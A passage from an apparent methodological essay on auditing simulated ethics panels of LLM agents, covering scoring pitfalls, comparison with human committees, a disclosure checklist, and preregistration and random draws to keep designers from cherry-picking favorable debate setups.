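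These results are encouraging, although the models are old and the measures can give odd scores on a moral panel. A Kantian agent that answers every objection well but keeps its position gets no credit for engagement, and a panel on which nobody ever moves gets a perfect balance score of 1. An agent that moves from −2 to 0 while the others average 2 counts as responsive, even if it never read their messages and only drifted back to the base model's default. To correct for this drift, the designer could calculate the same score for sealed monologues and subtract it. Pitre and colleagues warn that good scores don't guarantee that an outcome is correct or unbiased.

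The designer can also give the same case to human ethics committees and compare, for example, the final votes, how many members change sides and which objections lead to amendments. This would reveal differences that readers can't see in a transcript, but committees are expensive to convene and can be wrong. If a simulated panel were as sensitive to speaking order as people are, it would model a committee better but give worse advice. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) argues more generally that whether agents need to resemble people depends on the claim being made.

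### A minimum disclosure list

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and its intended use | Advice to a hospital needs stronger evidence than a list of arguments. |
| The question, the options and who wrote them | An option that isn't on the list can't win. |
| The seats, the reasons for choosing them and known omissions | Readers can see whose interests had no advocate. |
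| Every prompt, exactly as the model received it | Layout alone can change behavior, so a description of the persona isn't enough. |
| Exact model versions, settings and dates | A hosted model can change under the same name. |
| Who spoke when, who saw what and when the debate stopped | These rules can favor early speakers or stubborn models. |
| The counting rule, any judge's instructions and the fallback for ties or unreadable answers | Readers can recount the votes and spot verdicts that came from a default. |
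| The number of runs and the result of each, including pilots and failures | One run may be a fluke, and a selection of runs may mislead. |
| Each model's answers without a persona, and the no-peer results | The verdict may be the model's default. |
| The effect of each choice tested, and a list of those not tested | Readers can see how far the claim extends. |
| Transcripts, opening positions and final rankings | Others can check the summary and apply another voting rule. |
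| The registered plan, later changes to it, and the designer's interest in the outcome | Readers can judge how freely the designer could choose the result. |

A report should disclose what the software does when it can't read an agent's answer, because these fallbacks are easy to overlook. In Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the software recorded a defection if it still couldn't read the answer after one retry. A prompt that produced more unreadable answers would therefore have made the agents look less cooperative. A similar fallback on a moral panel could record a formatting error as a vote.

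Few hospital committees will read all this, so the designer should put the claim, the audit outcome and the main reasons for doubt on one page, and the details in an appendix.

### Can a designer still pick a favorable setup?

A designer can disclose everything about a debate and still mislead readers by choosing which debate to publish. Suppose the lottery wins in 30% of the setups that reviewers would accept. A designer who tries five of them at random has an 83% chance of finding at least one in which it wins. The report could then describe that setup accurately and omit the other four. The list above includes pilot runs, but readers can't tell whether the designer left some out. Cummins calls for more attention to the same danger in studies with simulated survey respondents.

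Designers can preregister a simulated deliberation by filing a dated plan with an independent registry before the official debates. The plan should specify the setups, the number of runs, the pass criterion and how to treat unreadable answers. It should also name a substitute in case the developer withdraws a model. Readers can then compare the plan with the report to see whether any setups are missing.

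Preregistration works less well for simulations than for experiments on people. A panel's designer can run hundreds of private debates and then register the setup that gave the desired result, which would be hard to do with medical trials. The registration date shows that the plan came before the official runs, but it can't rule out earlier private ones.

A public random draw would make private testing less useful. Reviewers first approve a list of acceptable setups, and the draw then decides which of them to run. If the lottery wins in 30% of the listed setups, it has a 30% chance of winning in a single randomly drawn setup, however many the designer tried in private. The designer could still fill the list with favorable setups, so people who oppose the lottery should propose some of them. Having someone other than the designer run the debates would also help.

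A hospital facing a ventilator shortage may not have time for any of this, but it could register a general procedure before an emergency and then fill in only the facts of the case. Designers also find unexpected problems, such as a persona that misstates its theory. They can correct the persona and run the panel again, provided they report both results and label the second as exploratory.
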